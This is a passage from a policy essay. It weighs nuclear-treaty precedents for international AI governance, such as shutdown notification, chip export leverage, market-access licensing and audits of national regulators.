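In 1986, Austria, Italy and Switzerland suggested a better trigger for notifying other states, based on what a government does rather than how much harm it expects abroad. For AI, a similar rule could require a state to notify others whenever it or a developer shuts down a model because of harm the model has caused. A developer might then keep a dangerous model running to avoid a report, but the EU code reduces that temptation by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

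A draft of binding rules prepared before an accident may be out of date by the time one happens, because AI may have changed so much, and it gives opponents more time to organise. It also does nothing to win the consent of the US or Chinese government. It would help most if an accident briefly made those governments willing to sign something, and they had to choose between a strong text that was ready and a weak one that could be written quickly.

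Reviews should be tied to market access. Aviation audits work because a country that fails can lose routes. Belfield proposes using access to computer chips in a similar way. Countries would regulate their own developers under standards set by an international AI agency, and a country without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. Many steps in making these chips depend on only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers.

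The chip proposal gives the leverage to the wrong governments. The United States and its allies control most of the supply, and the United States also hosts many of the companies that would bear the burden of review. It had similar leverage over nuclear exports in the 1990s and did not use it to obtain binding standards. China would probably see the scheme as an attempt to keep China behind. According to Hatz, one study concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, for the same reason.

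Countries that buy AI services could instead restrict access to their markets. If the states behind the Norwegian and Finnish proposal licensed only developers that had admitted independent reviewers, companies would have to accept review or lose those customers. Australia plans something similar on its own, but companies would find a group of countries harder to ignore. However, the United States might retaliate with tariffs, and anyone who had already downloaded open-weight models could still use them.

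**International audits should cover regulators before companies.** Belfield explains that in 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an AI organisation that would assess countries instead of companies, as ICAO does in aviation. It would see fewer commercial secrets, which matters when developers are rivals. But the United States currently has no federal regulator of AI models to audit, so the scheme would work only after the countries that host developers had passed their own laws. The audits might also miss serious problems, since foreign reviewers approved of Japan's nuclear regulator four years before the Fukushima accident.

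The Swiss amendment failed in 2015 largely because it covered old reactors. An AI treaty could avoid that objection by applying only to models released after it took effect. Negotiators would give up little, because within a year or two the treaty would cover most of the leading models anyway. Developers might respond by presenting a new model as an update of an exempt one, so the treaty would need to define what counts as a new model, which is technically difficult. Open-weight models already in circulation would also remain exempt.

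States accepted IAEA safety standards for projects the Agency assisted because they wanted the help. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises states access to peaceful nuclear technology if they comply with safeguards. An AI agency could likewise offer countries computing power or access to advanced models in return for admitting reviewers. This might spread good practice among countries new to AI development, but the countries with the leading developers don't need that help.

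Norway, Finland and their supporters could start by adopting a binding agreement among themselves and letting others join later. Without the United States and China, the agreement would cover few leading AI developers, so it would have the same weakness a strict nuclear treaty would have had in 1994. It could still bind developers elsewhere through market access if the group were large enough, which probably means including the whole EU. The EU would need persuading, because its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was already sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.
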